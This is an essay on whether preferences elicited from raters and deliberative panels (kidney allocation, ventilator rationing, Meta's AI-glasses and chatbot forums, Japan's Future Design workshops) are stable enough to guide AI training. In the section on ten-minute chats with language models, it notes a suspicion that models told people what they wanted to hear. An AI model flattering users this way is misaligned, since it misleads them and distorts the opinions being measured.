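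Throwing out unstable answers is risky because it can remove the close calls, which show where a rater draws the line. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the strong preferences, which cut 821 usable judgments to 291. Its model then predicted 72.8% of those, but this result covers only clear cases. Methods that save money by choosing the most informative next question will often pick close calls, so *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that such methods need a careful estimate of how much people's answers vary.

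Removing inconsistent raters can also change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent raters from a dataset on harmful requests, the majority view of whether a request was harmful flipped in 18.6% of cases. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. These raters may have been more careful, but a rater can also be very consistent by scoring almost everything near 100.

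Simplification differs from noise because it shifts answers in a consistent direction. In the kidney study, raters with stable answers relied more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have tired of reading eight lines about each patient, in which case a developer should trust the early answers and shorten the sessions. Or they may have learned through practice what they cared about, as Plott's discovered preference hypothesis would suggest, which would make the later answers better. The choices look the same in both cases, but a developer could test for fatigue by asking the raters again after a long rest, since any features they had ignored because they were tired ought to affect their choices again.

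If a rater has really changed her mind, averaging is a mistake because it blends her old view with her new one. The developer should ask again from time to time and replace the old answer with the new one. But real changes seem to be the minority, at least over a week or two. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their participants back for a third round, expecting that a change made for a reason would last. Instead, ratings that had crossed the midpoint once were more likely to cross again. People who said that thought or discussion had changed their mind accounted for only about 19% of the crossings. The kidney raters had even less reason to change than participants who had just watched somebody get an electric shock, because nothing about the patients was different.

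Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers can never distinguish these cases from choices alone and need to ask for reasons. This seems right, but asking for reasons can change people's answers. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes experiments in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms. A developer could ask only some raters for reasons, and only after they choose, to see how far their later answers drift from those of the other raters.

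### Steady and mistaken

The most stable raters in the kidney research were invented. In one version, their first rule was to give the kidney to the patient with more dependents, so they would choose a father of two over a father of one even if the father of one stood to gain twenty more years of life. They would give this answer every time they were asked, but few people would want a hospital to follow it.

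Real raters can be consistent for equally poor reasons. Keswani's team asked people who finished all five sessions how important each feature had been to them, and compared what they said with the weights implied by their choices. The gap was largest among people with stable answers, who said that more features mattered than they seemed to use. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, and it disappeared when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words. Still, it suggests that some raters are consistent because they ignore features they consider important, and a system trained on their choices would learn to ignore those features too.

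A rater may also answer a different question from the one the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and applies that meaning faithfully. Her scores would hardly vary between sessions, but they would not measure whether a distressed user felt supported. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) gave the same people differently framed versions of moral questions, and concluded that the results count against the reliability of some moral judgments. Repeating a question in the same words cannot reveal this problem, because a rater could answer each version consistently and still contradict herself between versions.

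## Public panels on ventilator rationing and AI glasses

The kidney raters worked alone, with eight facts about each patient. Members of a deliberative panel receive balanced information, question experts and discuss the problem with one another before they give their views. Organisers often use such panels for situations that few participants have faced. Some Americans discussed how to ration ventilators before COVID-19, and others have discussed how AI glasses should work once they are common. Researchers can now compare what people said about ventilators before the pandemic with what people said during it, but they cannot yet make a similar comparison for the glasses.

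### Seven hours on ventilators

In a flu pandemic as severe as that of 1918, American hospitals would have far too few ventilators. Researchers held 15 forums across Maryland to ask residents who should get one, then repeated the procedure with 30 people in Central Texas in March 2018. *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources* (Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues, 2020) compares the Texans' answers with those of 310 Marylanders.

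The Texans read a background document at home and then spent about seven hours in a hotel meeting room, for which they received $100. After an expert presented the flu scenario, they split into groups of four to seven and discussed six principles for rationing ventilators. Doctors could favour the patients most likely to survive the current illness, those likely to live longest, those who had lived through the fewest stages of life, or those most useful to others in the pandemic, such as clinicians. They could also treat whoever arrived first, or hold a lottery.

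Each group then wrote one or two questions for a panel of clinicians, ethicists and disaster experts. After lunch the groups discussed the harder question of whether a doctor may take a ventilator away from someone who would die without it to give it to another patient in the same position. Participants filled in surveys before and after the forum.

Saving the patients most likely to survive was the most popular principle in both states. 87% of Texans and 71% of Marylanders said doctors should use it often or always. Long-term survival came second, at 50% in Texas and 56% in Maryland. 10% of Texans and 4% of Marylanders wanted doctors to use a lottery that often. Some Texans disliked the lottery as a form of gambling, and one asked, "Are we going to play bingo with my life?" Texans accepted that a lottery could be fair but objected that it would not save the most lives.

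People were more divided on taking a ventilator away from a patient. About 62% of Texans and 63% of Marylanders said there were situations when doctors should do it, while 24% and 15% were unsure. Texans mostly accepted it when the patient was not improving and the ventilator might save someone else, and they wanted hospitals to explain the rules to patients at the start. Those who objected felt it changed the rules for someone who had already qualified, or that only God should decide when a person dies.

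The discussions also raised concerns outside the six principles. Texans repeatedly brought up family, and health professionals in San Antonio warned that families there make medical decisions together and would rebel if doctors imposed a decision on them. In Maryland, residents of neglected Baltimore neighbourhoods feared that hospitals would pass them over again, and rural residents feared that the cities would get most of the ventilators. These concerns are probably more useful to a health authority than the Texan percentages, since 87% means only 26 of 30 people. The organisers recruited those 30 through flyers, advertisements and social media posts, and 70% of them had a college degree. Schoch-Spana and colleagues call the findings suggestive.

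### When the pandemic came

*Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Buckwalter and Peterson, 2020) reports three online experiments run in April and May 2020 with 1,868 Americans. In the first experiment, each person read about a hospital with one rule for allocating lifesaving resources. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the policy was good and that they would choose that hospital for themselves or someone they loved.

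Two of the results match the forums' findings. When resources were scarce, people mildly approved of favouring patients with the best chance of recovery (4.6 on average) and disapproved of first come, first served (3.5). But they gave their highest rating (5.1) to treating the sickest patients first, which was not one of the forums' six principles, so votes on those principles could not have shown how popular it was.

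The 2020 experiment and the forums asked different questions about taking resources away, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. The experiment described hospitals' general policies, and the only one that people clearly approved of was never to take a resource from a patient who had neither recovered nor died. The forums had asked whether there were any situations in which doctors should take a ventilator away. Someone who would take a ventilator from a dying patient could say yes in the forum and still dislike a general policy of taking them away.

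The wording also changed how people could read "value". Among the Texans, 40% said doctors should often or always favour people of value to others in the pandemic. People in 2020 firmly rejected a hospital that favoured "those standing to contribute the most to society", rating it 2.2 out of 7. The first phrase suggests a nurse who will treat other patients, whereas the second could equally mean a rich businessman.

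In another survey, on 6 April 2020, Huseynov, Palma and Nayga asked 586 people to divide 100 ventilators among ten age groups of equally sick patients (*General Public Preferences for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources During COVID-19*, 2020). Respondents gave more to patients under 40 and fewer to those over 60. Huseynov and colleagues conclude that the public agrees with medical ethicists, who had recommended favouring younger patients when the outlook was otherwise the same. In the forums, only about a third of participants wanted doctors to favour people at earlier stages of life often or always. However, the patients in the survey differed only in age, so respondents who thought age mattered a little had no other factor to weigh against it.

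The online respondents were also younger, averaging between 37 and 39 years old, while more than half of the Texans were over 50. Where people live can matter even more. Buckwalter and Peterson cite results from the Maryland research in which 83% of participants in Howard County, but only 33% in East Baltimore, found saving the most lives often or always acceptable. Buckwalter and Peterson found less support for that principle than earlier studies had, and suggest that a real threat may have changed people's views. They also list differences in background and in the cases described as possible explanations, and their data cannot separate these.

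According to Buckwalter and Peterson, many hospital policies in 2020, perhaps most, were built around getting the most benefit from scarce resources, which resembles the forums' favourite principle. This is only weak confirmation of the forums' view, because clinicians and ethicists had briefed the forums, and members of the same professions advise on hospital policies. The agreement may partly reflect what experts had told the participants.

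A clean test would have been to ask the same Texans and Marylanders the same questions again in 2020. The pandemic had made the situation much easier to imagine, but even then few of them would have been on a ventilator or had to refuse one to somebody else.

### How a deliberative poll works

The Texas organisers wanted a varied group rather than a representative one. Deliberative polling, by contrast, aims to combine discussion with a representative sample. The political scientist James Fishkin developed it in the 1980s, and his Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University has run more than 150 such polls, according to *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026).

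Organisers first survey a random sample of the public. Participants then receive a briefing that outside advisers have checked for balance, with arguments for and against each proposal. They discuss the proposals in small groups, agree on questions for experts who hold competing views, and then answer the survey again. In the online version, software runs the video discussions. It gives each speaker up to 45 seconds, prompts people who have said nothing and intervenes if someone is rude.

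A control group answers both surveys but gets no briefing and joins no discussion. This matters because people may change their answers simply because time has passed or because they have thought about the question before. Researchers estimate the effect of the event as

(participants' change) − (control group's change).

The samples are less random than the description suggests. For a 2023 forum on chatbots, the polling company YouGov recruited from people who had already signed up to answer surveys. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that YouGov interviewed 4,082 of these people in the United States and found 1,357 who were interested in the forum. It invited 968, and 393 took part. The organisers can weight the answers to match the country's mix of ages, genders and education levels, but they cannot easily correct for the possibility that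 people who spend a weekend discussing chatbots find them more interesting than other people do.

### AI glasses now and in ten years

Meta sells glasses with a camera and an AI assistant. In November 2025 it organised a forum on such devices with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. The 319 American participants rated three proposals about how much autonomy the glasses should have. They also rated the same proposals for a world ten years later in which AI glasses are common. The table gives the percentages of participants before and after the forum.

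| Proposal | Support, today | Support, in ten years | Don't know or no answer, today | Don't know or no answer, in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide alone when to record | 18.2 → 16.0 | 21.8 → 16.2 | 13.3 → 3.9 | 11.2 → 4.3 |
| The glasses work out what to record but ask permission first | 41.3 → 46.0 | 46.9 → 40.5 | 14.9 → 4.4 | 11.5 → 5.9 |
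| The user controls when the AI processes anything, and it records only when told to | 72.5 → 85.5 | 74.1 → 82.6 | 10.0 → 1.9 | 9.2 → 2.1 |

Support for user control was nearly the same in both cases, perhaps because people want control over their own cameras whatever the year. In the discussions, panelists gave reasons that would still apply in 2035, such as strangers who do not want to be filmed and companies that might leak or misuse the recordings. Many also expected the glasses to be better at working on their own by then, and some worried about losing the ability to think critically.

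Or perhaps they could not picture a different world and so answered the same question twice. The future version described a world where many people wore AI glasses, but left out most of what would make life there unfamiliar. Someone who has just rated three proposals for the present day may also repeat her ratings to avoid looking inconsistent.

If participants had taken in the change, it should have affected some of their other answers. Before the forum, there were small signs that it had. 21.5% supported letting the AI assistant decide how people use the glasses in public today, compared with 14.6% for the future. For companies, the figures were 22.7% and 15.0%. After the forum, the difference for the AI assistant had disappeared (19.6% and 19.7%), and the difference for companies had halved. Two days of discussion seem to have made participants treat today and the future more alike, which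 would be surprising if discussion had helped them imagine the future.

Glasses that ask permission may be an exception, because support for them rose for today and fell for the future. People might accept an occasional interruption from a new gadget but find it annoying after years of wearing the glasses. However, neither change in the average ratings was statistically significant, so this pattern could be chance.

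The wish for control is probably robust, partly because it is so general that few people would reject it. The forum's answers about particular settings deserve much less trust. In a world full of AI glasses, most of the cameras pointing at a person would belong to other people, so controlling their own pair would do little for their privacy. Participants worried about filming strangers, but the three proposals covered only the participants' own glasses.

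Americans have also become less positive about AI. Before the 2023 forum, 49.8% of the American participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. Before the 2025 forum, only 38.2% of a new sample did. If opinion can change this much in two years, people living with AI glasses in 2035 may not share the values of people who imagined them in 2025.

Researchers could learn more by describing several detailed futures and showing each to a different random group. For example, employers might require the glasses in one future, while in another everyone's glasses might record every conversation. If all the groups gave the same answers, either their values would be very robust or they would be ignoring the descriptions, and researchers could find out which by asking about the details. They could also compare these answers with those of people who already wear such glasses all day. Organisers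 can also ask participants to speak as people who live in the future, as one Japanese town has done.

A forum on AI agents in the same month shows that support for AI that asks permission depends on the product. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to risky uses if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action. But fewer than half of the glasses forum's participants supported glasses that ask first. The difference makes sense if approving a bank transfer takes a moment while glasses would interrupt people all day. A system trained on the agents forum could wrongly predict that most people would support glasses that ask first.

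### Fewer people answered "don't know"

Support for user control over today's glasses rose by 13 points, but some of that came from people who had not had an opinion before. Among those who gave one, support rose from

72.5 / 90.0 = 81% to 85.5 / 98.1 = 87%,

which is only about half as much. For the future version, the same calculation gives a rise from 82% to 84%.

People who started with no opinion may have learned enough to form one. Or they may have made one up because they were embarrassed to answer "I don't know" after a weekend of discussion, which would be an extreme case of constructed preference.

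The forum's own quiz gives some reason to doubt that participants understood the technology they were evaluating. By the end, 60% could pick out an accurate description of AI wearables, up from 46%, but only 13% knew what kind of data language models use, about the same as before. Yet no more than 6% answered "don't know" to any of the three proposals. Some of their answers are still useful, because someone can fail a vocabulary question and know that she doesn't want a camera to switch itself on. But whether glasses could safely decide what to record depends on how the technology works, and the participants had learned little about that.

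*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compares participants in two earlier Meta forums with control groups that answered the survey twice without the briefing and discussion. In 2023, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants but stayed at about 8% in the control group. In a larger forum in 2022, it fell by 4 percentage points among participants and by less than 2 in the control group. The briefing and discussion therefore probably caused most of the fall, but the comparison cannot show whether the new opinions were informed or invented.

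Opinions that people already had were not very stable either. Goyal and colleagues measured whether participants kept their order from the most to the least favourable. They used a statistic called Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of people who keep their order minus the share who swap. On a typical question, tau was only 0.30 in the 2022 control group. A pair of people therefore stayed in the same order

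(1 + 0.30) / 2 = 65%

of the time, when pure chance would give 50%. In 2023 the figure was 69%. These people had received no briefing and discussed nothing with the others. Some of the swapping is trivial, because when most people answer 8 or 9 out of 10, a change of one point can move someone past many others. But it is a reason to trust the average of a panel more than any one member's rating.

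The order changed more among those who deliberated, on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. Goyal and colleagues see this as a sign that people were reconsidering their views instead of just converging on the middle. That is possible, but people who had become less certain and answered more randomly would produce the same result. A third survey some weeks later could help distinguish the two explanations, because reconsidered opinions should be more stable than random answers.

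A developer who uses panel results should therefore keep the "don't know" answers from the first survey, because they show which questions people could not answer before the briefing. Ratings that people gave only after the briefing should count for less.

### Chatbot users and non-users

The 2023 forum allowed a rough version of the comparison between patients and healthy people, because some participants had already used chatbots and others had not. It covered Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and about 60% of participants had used ChatGPT or something similar. Non-users were generally more cautious. In the United States, users were about 20 percentage points more likely to support humanlike chatbots, and 20 to 30 points more likely to say that people should be free to use chatbots as they like, including for romantic relationships.

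The gaps generally narrowed a little after the discussions, and in the United States users and non-users moved towards each other. Non-users may have learned from people with experience, as the students in the speed-dating experiment did. Users already had that experience, so they may have moved because they learned from the non-users' worries or simply compromised. Some gaps also grew. In Brazil, the largest disagreement between users and non-users after the discussions was about whether chatbots may be offensive if users know about it.

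The effects of experience and discussion are also hard to separate here, because the share of Americans in the forum who had used a chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% in the meantime. People also choose whether to use chatbots, so the original gap may have more to do with who likes the idea of them than with what people learn from using them.

Most opinions in the American part of the forum hardly changed relative to the control group. Participants' views shifted significantly more than the control group's on only four of 36 proposals, and about two such results would be expected by chance at the usual significance threshold. The largest change was a fall of 0.6 points, on a scale from 0 to 10, in support for chatbots using past conversations without telling the user. Participants in the other three countries changed their views on between seven and eleven proposals.

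Chang and colleagues argue that opinions that don't change after a weekend of counterarguments are also worth knowing. That is fair, but an opinion can stay the same because nobody raised the argument that would have changed it. The glasses forum had a control group too, but its report compares the two groups only as they were before the event, so it is unclear how much of the 13-point rise in support for user control came from the discussions.

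### A virtual world that shrank

The 2022 forum was about the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds that people would enter with headsets, which has not developed as planned. Meta was promoting it at the time and wanted to know who should deal with bullying in private, members-only spaces. More than 6,300 social media users from 32 countries discussed 56 proposals. Support for giving platform owners access to video from these spaces rose from 59% to 71%, according to *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*. Support for requiring creators of spaces with repeated bullying to take a moderation course rose from 67% to 78%. Harsher measures had less support, and only 43% wanted to remove such spaces.

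Meta had chosen private spaces so that the forum could advise it on products such as Horizon Worlds, its virtual reality platform. In early 2026 the company said that Horizon Worlds would become almost entirely a mobile app and would stop supporting Quest headsets in June. It then partly reversed this decision, saying that some virtual reality worlds would stay available (Road to VR, *Meta is Permanently Shuttering the VR Version of ‘Horizon Worlds’ in June*, 2026).

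The participants' judgments about what should happen if people bullied each other in such places could still hold. But much of the situation they judged is disappearing before many people have experienced it, so there will be less evidence to check their answers against. Their more general views, such as the preference for warnings and training over bans, may be the most useful because they could apply to other online spaces.

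### Who pays and who writes the briefing

The companies that pay for these forums also have an interest in the answers. Meta said in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) that outside partners would host the metaverse forum "on our behalf". Meta also picked the four countries for the 2023 forum. After a forum, Meta receives the survey results and the main themes of the discussions, while Stanford publishes the final report.

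As a safeguard, advisory committees check the briefings. The reviewers for the agents forum included the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. Microsoft, Oracle, Cohere, PayPal and DoorDash also took part in that forum, which makes it less likely that the questions suited only one company. In the 2022 forum, more than 80% of participants thought the briefing was balanced, but they were unlikely to notice any argument or option it left out.

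The choice of proposals may be a more serious problem than bias in the arguments. The glasses forum asked when the glasses should record, but none of its three proposals was to sell them without a camera. Public health researchers, who had no product to sell, also left "treat the sickest first" off the Maryland and Texas list. Panelists can complain about the options, as the Texans did when they brought up family, but the percentages only cover the options the organisers put on the form.

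In all ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, participants thought better of AI's effect on their lives after the forums than before, with rises from 1 point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. The briefings may have corrected needless fears, or they may have been slightly too favourable. Participants were not just telling Meta what it wanted to hear, since opposition to glasses that decide alone when to record rose from 55% to 73%. Even so, one in five participants in the glasses forum agreed that the discussion software sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

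The other people in the room also influence a participant's opinion. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to classify 6,232 statements from a 2021 forum at American colleges. When more people in a group spoke in favour of a proposal, the group's opinion moved further towards it. The same was true, somewhat less strongly, of members who had said nothing about the proposal. The link was stronger when speakers supported their points with examples or anecdotes, but new ideas made no comparable difference. The study cannot prove that the speeches caused the change. If they did, a single panel's verdict depends partly on who is in it, which is a reason to run many small groups instead of one.

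### Ten minutes with a language model

A weekend forum is expensive, so it would be useful to know whether a conversation with an AI system has similar effects. Hewitt and colleagues asked 4,088 Americans about proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including the 2023 chatbot forum. Each person was assigned to chat with one of six language models, such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed a topic from the polls, and the rest discussed travel as a control group. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

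Across the 65 proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the deliberative polls. People who had talked about travel showed no sign of this, so being asked the questions twice cannot explain it. Few of the American shifts in the 2023 forum were large enough to distinguish from the control group's, but finding the same pattern in a separate, later experiment is evidence that they were not all noise.

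However, the AI conversations hardly changed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models' replies tended to match what people wanted to hear, but did not test this. Another possibility is that people soften their views when they meet someone who disagrees with them, which doesn't happen in a private chat with an AI. If so, much of the average shift in a deliberative poll may come from information, and the narrower gap from meeting people with opposing views.

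Hewitt and colleagues do not want developers to train models to reproduce the opinion shifts seen in deliberative polls. A model could move opinion in the same direction by worse means, or in a different direction because it had better information. Public votes have shaped language models more directly, by supplying principles for their training.

These results also don't show how long the changes last. Participants took the follow-up survey at the end of the event or soon after, when the arguments were still fresh. In Simon's experiments, preferences that shifted during a decision returned to their starting point within a week, and a panel's opinions might do the same. The Stanford lab hopes that its forums will give companies "durable steers", and surveying the same participants a year later would test whether they are durable.

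Even lasting opinions can become outdated when the facts change. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and several other subjects because the relevant facts had changed in the few years since the polls, and they expect results about AI to need replacing soon. A company that designs glasses for 2035 would therefore need to keep asking people for their opinions, and to include wearers as soon as there are enough of them.

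## A Japanese town asked to speak for the year 2060

The panelists who judged AI glasses for 2035 spoke as themselves, and many seem to have pictured a world much like their own. In Yahaba, a commuter town of about 27,000 people in northern Japan, some residents instead imagined that they were living there in 2060 and argued for that generation's interests, while others represented the present generation.

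### A few futures instead of one forecast

Scenario planning is a more conventional way to make people think about an unfamiliar future. It goes back to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute where the strategist Herman Kahn described how a nuclear war might begin. The oil company Shell adopted it around 1970, and its planners described a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 crisis.

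Planners first list the forces that could affect a decision and pick out those that are important and hard to predict. They combine these into a few contrasting futures, then test each option in every one. For example, a town that has to replace its water pipes may not know whether its population will shrink or whether households will start recycling their own water, which gives four possible futures. Big new pipes would pay off in a growing town that still relies on mains water, but could waste money in the other three. Replacing the pipes a few at a time might not be the best plan in any future, but it could be tolerable in all four.

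Planners usually write the futures, though a computer can also generate them, for instance to train an AI system. Either way, participants judge each future from the outside, with their present priorities. The Yahaba organisers wanted to change those priorities too.

### Two teams from 2060

In 2015, Japan's Cabinet Office required every municipality to write a long-term vision for 2060. *Future Design* (Saijo, 2018) describes how the town of Yahaba wrote its vision in five monthly workshops, with four teams of five or six residents. Two teams planned as themselves, and the other two had to "travel to 2060 in a time machine" and draw up policies from there. Tatsuyoshi Saijo, an economist who helped develop the method, calls the people who play future residents an "imaginary future generation".

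The teams that spoke for the present proposed free medical care for children, shorter waiting lists for nurseries and more care homes for the elderly. They mostly wanted to improve existing services at no cost to themselves. The 2060 teams were more willing to change existing systems and built their plans around what the town already had. According to the Future Design Research Center, which Saijo founded, townspeople associate a local mountain with Kenji Miyazawa's story about a galactic railway, and one of these teams wanted to turn the mountain into a nature park named after him.

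Teams from the two sides then negotiated a joint plan, with a good deal of conflict at first. Keishiro Hara and colleagues reported in 2019 that more than half of the measures chosen came from the 2060 teams. But half of the teams were speaking for 2060, so about half of the measures would have come from them anyway if every team had been equally persuasive and had proposed equally many. The 2060 teams may also have had an advantage in the negotiations because it is awkward to argue against someone who claims to speak for your grandchildren.

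### What people said after playing both parts

In the first workshops, each team kept one role throughout, but in another round that Yahaba held in early 2017, everyone took both roles. The organisers invited 1,000 randomly chosen residents and accepted the first 26 who agreed. The residents planned the town's public housing or public buildings for 2050 in three sessions, about a month apart. They spoke as themselves in the first session and as people of 2050 in the second, and chose their own standpoint in the third.

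For the second session, the organisers asked participants to imagine travelling to 2050 without ageing, and to set aside their own interests and those of their families. Participants wore a happi coat, a traditional festival jacket, to remind them of the role. The rule about age meant that a woman of 70, who would otherwise expect to be dead by 2050, had to imagine being 70 that year and living with whatever the town had decided.

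Taking on the role changed what people worried about. On a five-point scale, agreement that the town's population was a serious problem rose from 4.00 to 4.48, while agreement that welfare was a serious problem fell from 4.62 to 4.39. The researchers suggest that a town inherits debt and depopulation from earlier generations but can largely deal with welfare as it goes along. The distinction is sensible, and people might well have overlooked it when thinking about their own needs.

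Agreement that "the people of today" were responsible for the problems rose from 3.25 after the second session to 4.00 after the third, but this result is harder to interpret. The researchers took it as a growing sense of responsibility. Participants gave the first rating just after a session spent pretending to live in 2050, however, so some may have taken "today" to mean 2050. Six of the 26 had also dropped out by the third session.

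After that session, 14 of the remaining 20 people gave the same rating for how much they had thought as people living now and how much they had thought as future people. The researchers concluded that one person can hold both standpoints at once. But people who tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says would produce the same pattern.

*Becoming Sympathetic to the Needs of Future Generations* (Nakagawa, Hara and Saijo, 2017) reports interviews with several residents about six months after they had played residents of 2060 in the first workshops. They described no conflict between their present and future selves, called the experience a joy, and found themselves thinking like future residents in everyday life. Saijo calls the effect robust based on these interviews. They suggest that the role stayed with people, but the interviewers had helped to develop the method, and remembering a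 role fondly doesn't show that someone would make the same choices again.

The same participants later discussed the town's water supply and proposed raising their own water rates, which the town did. Few results in this area involve a real cost, so this one deserves some weight. But Saijo mentions that a local official, Ritsuji Yoshioka, had held water workshops in Yahaba for seven years without any role-play. Residents in those workshops went from taking cheap, reliable water for granted to thinking it unreasonable to expect it without paying. The rate rise might therefore have happened without the role-play.

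### Water officials in 2050

Hara, Ikenaga and colleagues (2025) have since tried the method with 15 employees of the water bureau in Suita, a city of about 370,000 people near Osaka (*Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply*). The employees met five times in August and September 2022, in three groups of five. In the first session they planned as themselves. In the second they assessed decisions the bureau had made about 30 years earlier and wrote advice to the people who made them. In the remaining sessions they imagined they were living in 2050, speaking of that year in the present tense and of anything earlier in the past tense. If they slipped back into making predictions, a facilitator reminded them that they were supposed to be in 2050.

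Their plans changed a lot. One group had first expected a more efficient version of the existing service, with better leak detection and more ways to pay. Imagining itself in 2050, the same group described a city where the bureau mostly supplemented private supplies and maintained private purification equipment. Another group recommended testing drones and robots because of its experience in an earthquake it had invented, "the Great Kansai Earthquake of 2035".

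The officials also rated eight criteria for judging water policy. After taking the role, they rated safety and a stable supply as less important, and cost-effectiveness and better services as more important. Hara and colleagues link this to the future the groups had imagined, in which households handle much of their own water and the bureau is responsible for less. The change fits that future, but the officials were writing advice for a plan that starts in 2030, in a city that may still depend on the mains. If a developer trained an AI adviser for water companies on these ratings without the story behind them, the adviser would learn to give safe water less weight.

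Some of the ideas that seemed new also came from earlier sessions. In the first session, before anyone had taken a role, one group predicted that people would make their own water at home and that a large earthquake would strike in 2040. Hara and colleagues trace some later ideas to the session on past decisions. The ratings weren't very stable. Several moved back when the groups, still in the role, commented on one another's plans 11 days later.

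The past decisions show how easily such an exercise could go wrong. Around 1992 the bureau expected demand for water to keep growing and considered building a reservoir in a park. Demand turned out to be low and the bureau never built the reservoir. The officials of 2022 thought this had worked out well. An official in 1992 who played a resident of 2022 and relied on the bureau's forecasts would probably have asked for the reservoir.

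### Insight or obedience

The simplest explanation for the changed priorities is that participants followed instructions. An organiser who asks people to forget their own interests and speak for 2050 should expect fewer proposals about nursery places, even if the participants have gained no new understanding.

Participants may also have picked up what the researchers hoped to see. *Changes in perception and the effects of personal attributes in decision-making* (Hara, Naya and colleagues, 2023) describes workshops in Suita in 2019 with 24 residents and four officials. Before anyone took the role, a researcher explained why thinking as future generations mattered, and participants watched an illustrated story about the experiences of earlier role-players. Afterwards they reported a stronger sense of crisis about the future, but by then they knew roughly what a successful role-player would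 say.

*The promise of future design*, a report from the British foresight organisation SOIF, describes the method as role-play "to change attitudes and behavior towards future generations." The instructions supply part of the answer, which is acceptable for that purpose but a problem when someone treats the answers as a measurement of what people value.

Comparison groups can help to separate these explanations, and Saijo reports several. In a game with 210 students, each group of three chose to split either $36 or $27. If a group took the $36, both amounts fell by $9 for the next group. In some groups, one member had to negotiate on behalf of later groups. Researchers later repeated the game in Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, and in rural Bogra. In a different experiment, Japanese teams chose whether to postpone a public debt for at least 30 years or start sharing the burden now. The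 table gives the percentage of groups that chose the option better for later generations.

| Who took part | Nobody in the role | One member in the role |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Kochi, Japan | 28 | 60 |
| Residents of Dhaka | 31 | 29 |
| Residents of Bogra | 74 | 86 |
| Japanese adults, on public debt | 72 | 88 |

The role clearly can change decisions, though it had no effect in Dhaka. But telling one of three people to argue for an option should make that option more likely to win in any discussion. A fairer comparison would give one member of each comparison group a different cause to argue for. Guida, Klaser and Mittone designed a version that avoids having a single advocate (*Future Design in the Laboratory*, 2023). Every player imagines belonging to the next group and sends the others a short message as that future self, and the players decide individually.

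A variation in Dhaka also avoids the problem. All three members of a group first chose as if they belonged to a later generation, and this choice served as a request to their present selves. Then they chose as themselves, and voted if the two choices differed. In this version, 85% of groups left more for the next group. People may have done so because they wanted to look consistent, but it meant giving up real money.

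Other comparisons suggest that simpler exercises might produce much of the same effect. In a study of forest policy with 155 people, participants wrote advice to people living 30 years earlier, then played future residents. The most popular policy was the same after both exercises. In Matsumoto, people who played a future generation became more willing to wait for rewards, while those who planned as themselves did not. However, only the role-players had also worked through a timeline of the city from 1960 to 2060, and Saijo acknowledges that the timeline might explain the difference.

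Most of these studies come from researchers who developed the method or work closely with them. In an independent study, *When money is not enough* (Testori and Lo Iacono, 2026), 2,260 Americans took part in two online experiments in which groups of four drew on a shared pool of resources. Groups were more likely to leave enough behind if they knew that a new group would inherit what was left, even though nobody played a role. Such knowledge can't explain the result with the Japanese students, because all of them knew that other groups would follow. But the experiments suggest that a town could get some of the benefit more simply, by telling residents that other people will inherit the consequences.

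All these games have an advantage over Yahaba because everyone knows that the next group wants more money. Nobody knows whether the people of 2060 will want a nature park on the mountain. Researchers could ask them in 2060, but by then they will have grown up in a town that these decisions helped to shape, and may like the park because they have always had it. Researchers could get an earlier check by asking residents to speak for the town five years ahead, then putting the same questions to the people living there five years later.

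People who imagine the future also have to supply its details. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), a paper on experiments with future technology, warns that participants may use settings from science fiction they already know. Suita's officials imagined a 2050 with drones, underground shelters and 3D printers. Each of the three groups also imagined a different water system, so when their priorities differed, it was hard to tell whether they disagreed about what matters or about what would happen.

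Writing several detailed futures in advance would help here, as it would have with the AI glasses. If organisers gave each future both to role-players and to groups speaking as themselves, the two could not disagree merely because one had imagined an earthquake and the other had not.

### Exercises that somebody can score

Some exercises about the future have right answers, and they give mixed support to imagining the future in detail. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had people judge the likelihood of possible futures for Canada, including Quebec breaking away. When they worked through detailed scenarios, they tended to rate too many of them as likely, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most affected.

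Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that Quebec will leave Canada. She then reads four plausible stories of how it could leave and gives each one 10%. Her estimate has now doubled to 40%, although she has learned nothing new about Quebec.

Defenders of scenario planning can reply that scenarios are meant to prepare people for surprises, not to forecast. That is a good answer when planners want a policy that works tolerably in every future. It is less convincing when they must choose between earthquake-proof pipes and cheaper water, because the right choice depends on how likely an earthquake is. Role-players who speak of 2050 in the present tense may be especially prone to Tetlock's error, though he did not test them.

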